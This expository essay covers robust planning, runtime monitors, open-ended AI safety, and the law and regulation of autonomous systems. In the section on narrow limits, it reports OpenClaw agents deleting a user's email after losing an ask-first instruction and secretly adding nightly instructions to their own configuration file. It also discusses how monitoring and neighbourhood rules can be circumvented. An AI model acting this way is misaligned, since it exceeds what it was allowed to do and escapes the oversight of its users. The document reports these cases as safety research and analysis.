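Worst-case planning can be too cautious because it ignores how likely each outcome is. In *Concerns Regarding the Nondeterministic Model*, LaValle gives the example of a friend who offers either 1 euro in cash or a cheque for 1,000 euros that might bounce. A worst-case planner takes the euro, however rich and reliable the friend is. It would also send the robot along A even if something blocked B only once in a million trips, wasting five minutes on nearly every delivery.

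A planner can avoid such choices by leaving very unlikely events off the list, but then the guarantee no longer covers them. LaValle describes a sonar that occasionally misses its echo and reports an infinite distance. If the list includes this error, the sensor may appear useless in a worst-case analysis, but leaving it out means that performance isn't guaranteed when the error occurs. Route A's 10 minutes is likewise guaranteed only for the events somebody thought to list.

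### Planning with a range of odds

Suppose something blocked route B on 3 of the robot's last 40 trips along it. The best estimate of p is 7.5 per cent, which gives B an average of 9.1 minutes, so a planner who relies on this estimate alone takes B. But 40 trips is a small sample, and a 95 per cent confidence interval for p runs from about 2 to 20 per cent, so B's average could be anywhere from 6.1 to 16 minutes. A cautious planner judges each route by the highest average it could have, and takes A.

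This is set-of-distributions planning, which researchers usually study as *robust Markov decision processes*. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, writes the problem as

max over π of min over P in 𝒫 of R(π, P)

Here π is a policy, 𝒫 is the set of probability distributions that are plausible given the data, and R is the average total reward. (With costs instead of rewards, max and min switch places.) If 𝒫 includes every possible distribution, B's highest average is 60 minutes and the rule gives the worst-case answer.

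More data shrink the set. With 300 blockages in 4,000 trips, the estimate is still 7.5 per cent, but the upper limit falls to about 8.4 per cent. This lowers B's highest average to 9.6 minutes, so the cautious planner switches to B. However, a robot that always takes A never collects these data. The engineer could send it along B on one trip in 20, chosen at random so that the trials don't always fall at the same hour. Even if the true chance of a blockage were 20 per cent, this would add only 18 seconds to the average trip.

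This caution helps because the best plan for one set of probabilities can be a poor plan for another. A planner who assumes 5 per cent when the true probability is 20 per cent takes B and averages 16 minutes instead of 10. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, warn that the best plans may be very sensitive to such errors. Their earlier paper, *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (2003), describes a kind of probability set for which finding a robust plan takes practically no extra computing.

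A range for each corridor can still make the planner too cautious. Suppose a delivery needs two corridors in a row, each with the same times as route B. The only obstruction is a spare bed, which blocks one corridor or the other 22 per cent of the time. Each corridor's chance of being blocked could be anywhere from 2 to 20 per cent, but the two always add up to 22. The trip therefore averages 10 + 55 × 0.22 = 22.1 minutes, however the 22 per cent is divided. Taking the worst figure for each corridor separately gives 16 + 16 = 32 minutes, so the planner would prefer a 25-minute detour.

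The standard methods usually assume there are no such links, a property called *rectangularity* (survey by Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024). *Robust Markov Decision Process: Beyond Rectangularity* (2018) notes that this assumption can lead to highly conservative plans, but that allowing every kind of link makes the problem intractable. It proposes a compromise in which a few shared factors, like the spare bed, determine all the probabilities.

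### Safeguards that need no forecast

One morning a contractor covers the floor of route A with plastic sheeting, and the robot's wheels slip on it. The planner calculated odds only for the corridor being clear or blocked, so it did not account for a slippery floor.

*Feedback* is the oldest remedy. If the robot is programmed to roll 20 metres and turn left, but slipping shortens the distance by a tenth, it turns after 18 metres and hits the wall. Suppose instead that it measures the distance to the junction with its scanner, drives half of that distance and measures again. On the plastic sheeting, each step covers 45 per cent of the remaining distance instead of 50. After ten steps the robot is about 5 centimetres from the junction, and the engineer did not have to account for the sheeting in the program.

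If each correction removes a fraction g of the error e, the next error is (1 − g)e, which shrinks as long as g is between 0 and 2. The engineer chose g = 0.5. If the wheels moved the robot five times as far as she expected, g would be 2.5 and the robot would overshoot by more each time. Feedback can therefore correct for unforeseen disturbances, but it needs a sensor that measures the right quantity and a rough forecast of how the machine responds, here to within a factor of four.

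*Defining Autonomy and Measuring its Levels* (Antsaklis, 2019) suggests treating the degree of autonomy as the size of the region within which a system acts safely on its own. A controller that adapts to changes in the machine covers a larger region than a fixed feedback rule does.

*Limits on action* work even when the planner is wrong about everything, and the engineer doesn't have to know why the robot was heading towards a person. A governor on the motor can hold the robot to 0.5 metres per second. If the brakes slow it by 1 metre per second every second, it stops within 12.5 centimetres, compared with 50 centimetres from 1 metre per second. But the limit applies on every trip, so a route that takes 10 minutes at 1 metre per second would take 20.

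A *runtime monitor* is a simple program that checks a complicated one as it runs and switches to a safe fallback if it detects a problem. On the sheeting, the monitor could compare the distance the wheels have turned with the distance the scanner measures, and stop the robot if they differ by more than 5 per cent. Sifakis and Harel describe a trend towards such checks during operation.

A monitor helps only if it detects the problem early enough for the fallback to work and the fallback is safe in that situation. Stopping, for example, is safe in most corridors but not in a fire doorway. The main drawback in daily use is false alarms. If the robot has a false alarm once in 200 trips and meets a real danger once in 2,000, ten of every eleven stops will be unnecessary. The staff may then start ignoring the monitor or switch it off.

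*Time-outs* can change the original choice of route. Route B takes 60 minutes only because the robot waits for a porter. Suppose the robot instead waits 5 minutes at an obstacle 2 minutes along route B, then turns back and takes route A, which takes 10 minutes. The whole trip then takes 2 + 5 + 2 + 10 = 19 minutes.

| Rule | Route A | Route B | Route B with a time-out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average, 5 per cent chance of blockage | 10 | 7.75 | 5.7 |
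| Highest average, 2 to 20 per cent | 10 | 16 | 7.8 |
| Worst case | 10 | 60 | 19 |

The cautious planner now takes B too. With the time-out, B is faster on average unless the chance of a blockage is above 5/14, or about 36 per cent, so a rough estimate of that chance is enough. The time-out also works for any obstacle, including kinds that nobody has thought of, but the robot sometimes gives up just before the way clears.

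The time-out works only because the robot can turn round. If a door locked behind it at the start of route B, giving up would achieve nothing. Engineers therefore prefer *reversible steps*. For example, a program can move files to a holding folder for a month instead of deleting them, although this uses storage. Engineers also make the machine ask a person before it takes a step that nobody can undo, which takes that person's time.

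### Ashby's law of requisite variety

In the 1950s the British cyberneticist Ross Ashby worked out how many different responses a controller needs. *The Law of Requisite Variety* states his result as

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

V is variety, which we can measure as the base-2 logarithm of the number of possibilities. D is the set of disturbances, R is the set of responses, and E is the set of results that the controller fails to prevent. K is the variety absorbed by passive buffering, such as a padded bumper that makes small knocks harmless.

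Two different disturbances that get the same response will lead to two different results. Suppose a delivery robot can meet eight kinds of obstacle (3 bits of variety) but can only wait or turn round (1 bit). Without buffering, at least 2 bits of variety remain, so its deliveries will end in at least four different ways. It needs eight responses to get the same result every time.

Principia Cybernetica Web's *Law of Requisite Variety* adds that even a controller with enough responses can choose among them only as well as its information allows. For example, a robot with eight responses has to guess which one to use if its sensor reports only "obstacle".

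An emergency stop can deal with every kind of danger because its goal is only to keep the robot from running anyone over. A stationary robot meets that goal whatever made it stop. This is consistent with the law of requisite variety, since the different disturbances all lead to the same result in this respect. But stopping doesn't get the parcel to the ward. Delivering it whatever happens would take as many responses as there are ways to be held up, and nobody can list those in a real hospital. The owner can employ porters, who can respond in far more ways than the robot, or let the robot invent its own responses, which makes its behaviour harder to predict.

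### Recording a run so that it can be replayed

The replay test also helps engineers repair a system. With a complete log of the seed, the inputs and the software version, an engineer can rerun a failure and inspect any variable at any step. She can change one input at a time to find which one caused the failure, or check whether a repaired program still fails in the same way.

The seed takes up perhaps 32 bytes, but the sensor readings take far more. A scanner that records 1,000 distances ten times a second, at two bytes each, produces 72 megabytes an hour, and a camera produces much more. One way to reduce storage is to keep only the last ten minutes of readings, about 12 megabytes for the scanner, and save them whenever the monitor stops the robot. The saved readings won't show the start of a failure that began earlier, such as a map error that is several days old.

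A recording is also of limited use for testing a repaired program. If the old program turned left and the new one turns right, the stored pictures show a corridor the robot is no longer in. To test the program beyond that turn, the engineer needs a simulator or another trip.

### Randomness added on purpose

A designer may want the robot to be unpredictable to an opponent. Suppose it patrols at night and can guard either the pharmacy or a storeroom. A thief can take drugs worth £3,000 from an unguarded pharmacy or equipment worth £1,000 from an unguarded storeroom, and gets nothing from a guarded room. If the robot guards the pharmacy with probability q, the thief can expect £3,000 × (1 − q) from the pharmacy and £1,000 × q from the storeroom. He will choose the room with the higher expected value, so the designer can minimise his expected gain by making the two values equal. This happens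 at q = ¾, when he can expect £750 from either room.

Any fixed schedule is worse for the hospital once the thief learns it. If the robot always guards the pharmacy, he takes £1,000 a night from the storeroom. If it alternates between the two rooms, he averages £2,000 a night. Choosing the room by a fair coin toss isn't ideal either, because he can still average £1,500 a night from the pharmacy.

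All this assumes that the thief chooses a room before he knows where the robot is. If he can watch it leave its charger, he goes to the other room and takes an average of £1,500 a night under the ¾ policy. Always guarding the pharmacy would then be better. Suilen and colleagues make the same point about robust planning in general, where the best policy can change if nature's action is allowed to depend on the robot's latest action.

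Randomness can also protect against an opponent who makes one choice and can't change it. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, one action leads to a good state and another to a bad one, and an adversary has fixed which is which. A policy without memory does best by choosing between them with equal probability, which secures half the possible reward. A policy with memory needs to randomise only once, because the first result reveals which action leads to the good state and it can choose correctly from then on.

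Grand-Clément also mentions that a randomised decision may be hard to explain, for example to doctors when the decision is about treatment, because a random number generator makes part of it. The hospital's manager would face the same problem after a burglary. The robot was in the storeroom because of a random draw, and the manager couldn't tell from a single night's log whether the policy was a good one.

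### Creativity and control in open-ended systems

So far the engineer has chosen which actions the robot can take. Suppose she now lets it invent new ways past obstacles and rewards each new manoeuvre that gets a parcel through. She wants parcels to arrive without anyone getting hurt, but the robot is rewarded only for new manoeuvres that work. It might also learn to seek out crowded corridors, because more obstacles give it more chances to earn the reward.

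*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) distinguishes the *ideal objective*, the *explicit incentives* and the *agent incentives*. In ordinary machine learning, the explicit incentive is nearly always a direct translation of what the designer wants. In open-ended search, it is usually a guess about what will start a creative process. Biological evolution, for example, rewarded survival and reproduction, and it produced human intelligence but also people who use birth control. Open-ended search is difficult to control because the designer influences it indirectly, as a regulator influences an economy.

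Tighter control may also remove the reason for using such a system. Ecoffet and colleagues compare two societies that want the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever interests them and share everything, so someone may publish a design for a better weapon. In the other, a central agency decides what scientists work on and what they may tell each other, which would probably slow progress greatly.

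The evidence on whether people can steer open-ended processes is mixed. Breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations. But an attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees", and cane toads released in Australia to control pests caused great damage and failed to control the pests. Ecoffet and colleagues offer few confident recommendations and leave open whether the tension between control and creativity can be resolved.

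One experiment they propose is to run a search for a while, copy its state and continue each copy with a different random seed. If the copies end up in similar places, the process is more predictable than its details suggest. Another tests whether a search can find good solutions without ever trying a disastrous one, for example by discovering as many new ways of moving as possible without crashing into a wall. The delivery robot would have to learn not to push an occupied bed, and do so without ever having pushed one. A simulator would let it make the mistake harmlessly, but what it learns there may not carry over to a real ward.

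In *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) present several possible safeguards as directions for research. A designer could confine exploration to behaviour close to what is already known to be safe, or limit how much each new product may differ from the last. Automatic monitors that need little compute could screen everything and pass doubtful cases to more capable monitors or to people. The overseers could also keep learning, and testing would continue for as long as the system runs.

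The neighbourhood rule has a weakness if the neighbourhood can move. Suppose the robot safely passes people at a distance of 50 centimetres and may try anything within 5 centimetres of an approved manoeuvre. If each successful manoeuvre joins the approved list, ten steps can bring the distance down to zero. To prevent this, the engineer has to measure every new manoeuvre against the original 50 centimetres, which also limits how inventive the robot can be. Layered monitoring has a similar weakness, because a person never sees what the first monitor fails to flag.

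Sheth and colleagues also describe a trilemma between speed, novelty and safety, in which improving any two must worsen the third. Their example is OpenClaw, an agent program that reportedly passed 300,000 users within 60 days of launch. Its public registry grew to more than 5,400 add-on skills, and a security audit found 512 vulnerabilities there. Growth outpaced safety work in this case, but one case doesn't establish that the trade-off is unavoidable. A better monitor could make a system safer without slowing it down, so the trade-off is unavoidable only for developers who already use the best safeguards available.

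Some researchers expect groups of open-ended agents to settle into cooperation without outside control. Sheth and colleagues reply that cooperation in a controlled setting may not last in a long, loosely constrained run. Other researchers doubt that anyone can enforce safety on open-ended systems, or fear that trying to do so would remove the systems' benefits.

### Is a narrow limit on actions enough?

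A machine that can't do much harm often doesn't need to be predictable. For example, operators can let a light robot develop any new behaviour if it can't exceed half a metre per second or leave the ground floor. People accept unpredictable games and art programs for the same reason.

But the machine must not be able to change the limit. Sheth and colleagues report that an OpenClaw agent was told to ask before acting on its user's email. When its working memory filled up, the program condensed the contents and lost that instruction, and the agent began deleting messages. The user couldn't stop it remotely. Another OpenClaw agent reportedly set up a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed for two weeks. An instruction in a machine's memory is just one input to its policy, whereas a governor on a motor limits the motor's speed whatever the policy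 does. Even an outside limit can be missing without anyone knowing, as with the misconfigured test environment that left Claude models connected to the open internet.

A limit on single actions may also fail to limit what a sequence of them can do. A robot that always moves slowly and gently can still block the door of the operating theatre during an emergency. The engineer can add a rule about that door, but she then has to foresee such events again.

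The reply is weakest for machines that only give people information. A system that proposes scientific discoveries may have no arms, wheels or internet access, but Sheth and colleagues point out that one of its discoveries might help someone make a dangerous biological agent. Restricting the form of the output helps only if it also restricts the content. A robot that can report only which of 400 rooms needs attention conveys less than 9 bits per report, which leaves little room for either dangerous or useful instructions.

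Ashby's law explains why the limits that make a machine safe also make it less capable. A robot that can only drive and stop can't move a trolley or take up the plastic sheeting, so a porter still has to do these jobs.

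## Where do law and certification depend on the distinction?

Lawyers and regulators rarely need to know whether a machine uses true randomness. In contract disputes, determinism matters mainly because it helps a court trace what a program did back to the person who wrote it. Regulators of medical devices and aircraft care more about whether a system keeps learning after approval. Most official definitions of autonomous weapons depend on whether a human takes part in selecting and attacking the target.

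### A trade at 250 times the market price

Quoine ran a platform in Singapore where people traded cryptocurrencies. It also made about 98 per cent of the platform's market-making trades, by placing standing offers that kept the market supplied. On 13 April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that fetched prices from other exchanges, so the program stopped placing orders. By 19 April so few orders were left that the platform's software treated two customers, who were trading with borrowed ether, as unable to cover their loans. The software automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.

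Another trader, B2C2, used a program that its director, Maxime Boonen, had written almost entirely himself. The program normally calculated its prices from the 20 best orders on the platform. Boonen had added a "deep price" of 10 bitcoin per ether so that the program would have a figure to start from even if there were no orders. With the order list nearly empty, the program offered ether at about that price, roughly 250 times the going rate, and the platform's software accepted. In 13 trades, B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether worth about 12 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

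Quoine's main defence was *unilateral mistake*. In Singapore, a contract is void if one side is wrong about a fundamental term and the other side knows it. A court can also set a contract aside if the other side only ought to have known and behaved unconscionably. Both rules require the court to examine a person's state of mind, but no one at B2C2 knew about the trades when the programs made them.

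In the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), four of the five judges looked at what the programmer, Boonen, knew. They reasoned that B2C2's program was deterministic, by which they meant that it always gives the same output for the same input, so they could trace its output back to him. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept his deep price, and whether he was trying to profit from that. They also counted anything he learned between writing the program and the trades. Otherwise a trader could notice somebody else's error and leave his program running to exploit it.

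Quoine lost on two grounds. The majority held that the customers had wrongly assumed the platform would not fail, which was a mistake about the circumstances rather than about a term of the contracts. And even if that mistake counted, Boonen had not known about it. He had set the deep price mainly to keep his program running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened, and he thought a trade at that price was unlikely.

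The fifth judge, Jonathan Mance, would have let Quoine cancel the trades. He proposed asking what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning what had happened. Boonen had emailed Quoine at 6.15 the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". The majority replied that the email showed only what he thought afterwards. Mance objected that their test was nearly impossible to meet, because Boonen would have had to know in advance that no one could ever trade at his price except by mistake. He also called computers "outworkers, not overlords". The majority answered that the traders had chosen to let programs make contracts without a final human check, and that the court should not add one for them.

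### Does the ruling need determinism?

The majority restated their definition of "deterministic" as meaning that the program could not develop its own responses to varying conditions, but this is a different property from always giving the same output for the same input. If Boonen's program had used a Geiger counter to vary each price by up to 1 per cent, the same input would no longer have given the same output. The strange price would still have come from the figure of 10 that Boonen typed in, and the court could still have asked him why he chose it.

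Suppose B2C2 had used a trained neural network with frozen weights and exact arithmetic. The network would meet the majority's definition, but nobody would have chosen the price of 10. Asking the programmer what he had in mind would reveal how he trained the network and perhaps what he feared it might do, but not why it made that offer. The majority's method depends on tracing the output to a person's choice. B2C2's program happened to be both deterministic and traceable, so the judges did not need to separate the two properties.

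They limited their rule to deterministic programs and did not decide how to treat others. The trial judge had expected the law to develop, particularly for a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own". Mance's test would be easier to extend to such a computer, because it depends on how the trade would look to a trader who knew the facts, regardless of who or what had set the price.

### Orders that nobody expected

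In July 2024, the UN's trade law commission (UNCITRAL) adopted a model law on automated contracting, a text that countries can copy into their own legislation. UNCITRAL (2025) published it with an official guide. The UN General Assembly's *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024), a resolution passed without a vote, recommended that every country consider it.

The model law covers automated systems whether they operate "in a deterministic or non-deterministic manner". Under article 7, the parties can agree on who an automated action is attributed to. If they haven't, it is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose, and an unexpected outcome alone doesn't change this. Suppose the hospital lets its delivery robot order its own batteries, and one night the robot orders 4,000 instead of the usual four. The order is attributed to the hospital, even though nobody there knew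 about it.

Article 8 may still protect the hospital. The supplier can't rely on the order if the hospital could not reasonably have expected it, and if the supplier knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the hospital didn't expect it. A supplier who has sold the hospital four batteries a year probably couldn't rely on this order. If the order were for six, the supplier would have no reason to suspect that it was unexpected, so the hospital would have to pay.

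According to the guide, the drafters were thinking mainly of non-deterministic systems that use artificial intelligence, which they consider unpredictable by nature. But article 8 also covers deterministic systems and ordinary programming errors. The test is what each side could reasonably expect, whether the 4,000 came from random sampling in a language model or from a misplaced decimal point in a fixed rule.

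Article 8 might have helped the customers in Quoine's case, but it doesn't specify when the other side needs to have known, which is the point on which Mance and the majority disagreed. Any agreement between the parties also overrides it, and Quoine's terms made completed orders irreversible. UNCITRAL made article 8 optional, so a country can adopt the rest of the model law without it. The drafters also considered a general rule for establishing a user's state of mind when a machine acts alone, but left that to judges.

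### What is a locked algorithm?

In a 2019 discussion paper, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) called a medical algorithm *locked* if it gives the same result each time it receives the same input and does not change with use. The definition joins repeatability to the absence of learning after release. Four programs that look for tumours in lung scans show how these can come apart:

| | Does not change with use | Keeps learning in use |
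| --- | --- | --- |
| Same scan gives the same result on the same day | A frozen network | A network that retrains every night |
| Same scan may give different results on the same day | A frozen network that makes random draws | A network that retrains every night and makes random draws |

Only the frozen network without random draws is locked. The network that retrains every night can be deterministic in the strict sense, since an engineer who restores Monday's weights will get Monday's result. But the same scan may get a different result in March than in January. If "each time" covers the whole life of the device, repeatability rules out any learning that affects results, and it also rules out random draws, even in a network that doesn't learn.

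The two departures from "locked" cause different problems for a regulator. Suppose the frozen network with random draws flags a borderline scan 60 per cent of the time. Two readings of that scan will disagree 48 per cent of the time, which may frustrate doctors. But the manufacturer can measure the network's error rate before selling it, and that figure will remain valid as long as hospitals use the network on similar patients. The network that retrains every night keeps changing after it is measured, so an error rate from January may not apply to the version in use in March.

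The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), concentrates on changes to a device after it is authorised. The FDA first issued the guidance in final form in December 2024 and published the current version in August 2025. A manufacturer can submit a *predetermined change control plan* when it first applies to sell a device. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new marketing application. According to Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, the plan should describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and assess their effects. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2024) expected such plans to be particularly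 useful for devices designed to evolve over time.

Suppose the lung program finds 90 per cent of tumours in its original tests. Its plan might let the manufacturer retrain it for a new make of scanner, if each new version still finds at least 90 per cent of tumours in a fixed set of test scans and raises no more false alarms than the original. A version that finds 91 per cent with no more false alarms could go to hospitals at once. A version that also diagnosed heart disease would be outside the plan and need a new application. The regulator can approve a range of future versions without seeing them only because somebody has described the range and the test for staying in it. A device that invented new kinds of diagnosis would not fit such a plan.

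### Aircraft systems that have stopped learning

Aviation regulators have had to separate the same two properties. *Autonomy Research for Civil Aviation* (2014) covers "adaptive/nondeterministic" systems as a single category, though the US National Research Council recognised in it that a nondeterministic system need not be adaptive. Adaptive systems learn from experience, so their response to the same inputs changes over time. Nondeterministic systems, which in the report's broad usage include those that behave randomly, may respond differently to identical inputs because of internal or external influences.

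It had a reason to group them, since both weaken the evidence from a single successful test. Suppose the hospital's new drone for carrying blood samples lands safely in a side wind. If it chooses its approach partly at random, it may do something else on the next flight in the same wind. If it learns from every landing, it may have changed by next month. Repeated tests show how often a randomised drone fails, within the usual statistical limits, but if the drone keeps learning, someone also has to limit what it can learn or test it again after it has changed.

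Regulators have since distinguished systems by whether they keep learning in service. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers systems whose training ends before approval and excludes those that go on learning in operation. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) distinguishes *learned* AI, which is static in use, from *learning* AI, which keeps changing. A drone whose landing network no longer changes is learned AI, even though no engineer wrote its rule for landing.

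A frozen network can be deterministic and still be hard to certify. Freezing it makes the drone's tests repeatable, apart from random draws or rounding differences, but doesn't show that the network will handle wind conditions nobody tested. For that, the manufacturer needs evidence that the training data cover the conditions in which the drone will fly, and that the network behaves sensibly between the training examples.

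### Who or what selects the target?

Taddeo and Blanchard (2022), in *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, collected 12 official statements from states and international organisations, made between 2012 and 2020. They include one from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). Eleven of them can be sorted by what makes a system autonomous and whether it has to be unpredictable:

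| | What the definition depends on | Unpredictability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US, ICRC, Norway, Switzerland, Germany | A machine replaces people in using force, usually in selecting and attacking targets | Not mentioned |
| Netherlands | No human intervention, and nobody can stop an attack after launch | Not mentioned |
| Canada | The system devises and selects its own courses of action | Not mentioned |
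| France | No human supervision of any kind | Expected, because the weapon would probably learn |
| China | Five features, including no human control and no way to stop the weapon | Required: it learns in ways that exceed human expectations |
| UK | The system understands a commander's intent | Possible in individual actions |
| NATO, for autonomous systems in general | The system decides and acts to reach goals | Possible, whereas an automated system is predictable |

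(Israel's statement is mainly a warning against describing weapons as "deciding" anything, since people always decide to use them.)

A ship's gun might be set to fire at anything approaching faster than 300 metres per second. It follows a fixed rule, and its crew can switch it off at any time. Once the crew has turned it on, it selects and attacks targets by itself, so it is an autonomous weapon under the American and ICRC definitions. It is not autonomous under the Chinese definition, because it doesn't learn and the crew can stop it. The British definition also excludes it, because it doesn't understand anything. NATO would call it automated, and NATO's distinction is close to the one Cummings drew between automated and autonomous systems. Adding a random number generator to the gun would not change its status under the American definition.

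Taddeo and Blanchard criticise definitions of autonomous weapons that set a very high threshold. The UK defined them as systems that understand a commander's intent, and stated that it had no plans to develop or acquire them. The campaign group Article 36 pointed out that this could sound progressive without restricting anything, because no existing system has that ability. China's support for a ban has a similar weakness if the ban covers only weapons that nobody can stop and that learn beyond what people expect.

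Under Taddeo and Blanchard's own definition, an autonomous weapon must at least be able to change its internal *states* to reach a goal in a changing environment, without another agent's direct intervention. It may also be able to change its own *transition rules*. In the notation s' = f(s, u), the ship's gun changes s when it turns towards a missile, while a gun that learned to recognise new targets would change f. Taddeo and Blanchard also separate autonomy from control, since a person may still supervise and be able to stop a weapon that can operate alone. They think governments should decide how much control to keep, however autonomous the weapon could be.

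They regret that the American and ICRC definitions leave out learning. But learning is optional in their own definition, so it doesn't affect whether something counts as an autonomous weapon. Learning matters more when a state reviews a weapon before using it, as Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires. (The campaign group takes its name from this article.) The reviewers have to foresee the weapon's effects, but a weapon that keeps learning in the field changes after they have examined it. The FDA has the same difficulty with medical software, and the FAA has it with aircraft.

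The US Department of Defense kept its definition of an autonomous weapon system almost unchanged when it revised its directive in January 2023. The term still means a system that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The directive covers learning in its testing rules, which require a system to be tested again if it changes, for example through machine learning.

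Government experts have discussed these weapons at the UN in Geneva since 2017 and must report to a review conference in November 2026. In 2019 they concluded that autonomous functions in identifying, selecting or engaging a target were among the weapons' essential characteristics, and listed predictability and self-adaptation only as potential ones. Their 2025 draft text described a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify or select a target and engage it without human intervention in those tasks. So the American directive and the UN draft both define these weapons by the absence of human direction, and neither requires them to be unpredictable.

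### Autonomy and adaptiveness in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act (2024) mentions autonomy and learning separately. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates "with varying levels of autonomy" and "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The system must infer from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The preamble describes autonomy as some independence from human involvement and adaptiveness as self-learning that lets the system change while in use.

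The Act's definition says that an AI system "may" adapt after release, so a system that never learns after release can still qualify. The delivery robot is probably outside the definition if it follows only rules written by people, however long it works alone, because the preamble excludes such systems. It is probably inside if it has a frozen policy that it learned from examples. Adding random choices would not change either result, because the definition does not mention determinism or randomness.

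Adaptiveness matters later, when somebody has to approve the system. A substantial change to a high-risk system normally requires a new assessment. For systems that continue to learn, the Act exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment. The FDA's change plans work in much the same way.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that some learning machines leave nobody who can fairly be held responsible for what they do. We normally hold people responsible only for what they can control, and control requires knowing enough about what will happen. The maker of a machine that learns in use doesn't write the rule it ends up following, and its operator can't predict that rule. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept a gap that its traditional ideas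 of responsibility can't fill. Taddeo and Blanchard consider the gap particularly worrying for weapons because the stakes are high.

Suppose the delivery robot learns to push fire doors open with its front edge because this saves time, and it knocks over a patient behind a door. No programmer programmed this behavior, and the hospital followed the manual. The gap in responsibility comes from learning after release, not from chance. If a programmer had told the robot to choose at random between pushing the door and waiting, she would have foreseen both actions and would be responsible for allowing the push.

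The law can fill part of the gap without requiring that anyone foresaw the accident. Many legal systems make the keeper of a dangerous animal pay for the harm it does, even if the keeper was careful, and a legislature could treat the keeper of a learning robot the same way. Matthias could answer that this compensates the patient but still leaves nobody to blame.

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard replies that responsibility is more flexible than Matthias assumes and that our existing practices can cover new technology. We can apply this to the robot by looking at earlier decisions. Its maker sold it knowing that it would keep learning, and the hospital chose to use it among patients. Neither could have predicted the incident with the door, but both could have limited how hard the robot pushes, retested it after it changed, and watched for new habits. If they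 did none of this, we can blame them for that omission. If they took every reasonable precaution, there may be nobody to blame, as with many accidents that involve no learning machine.
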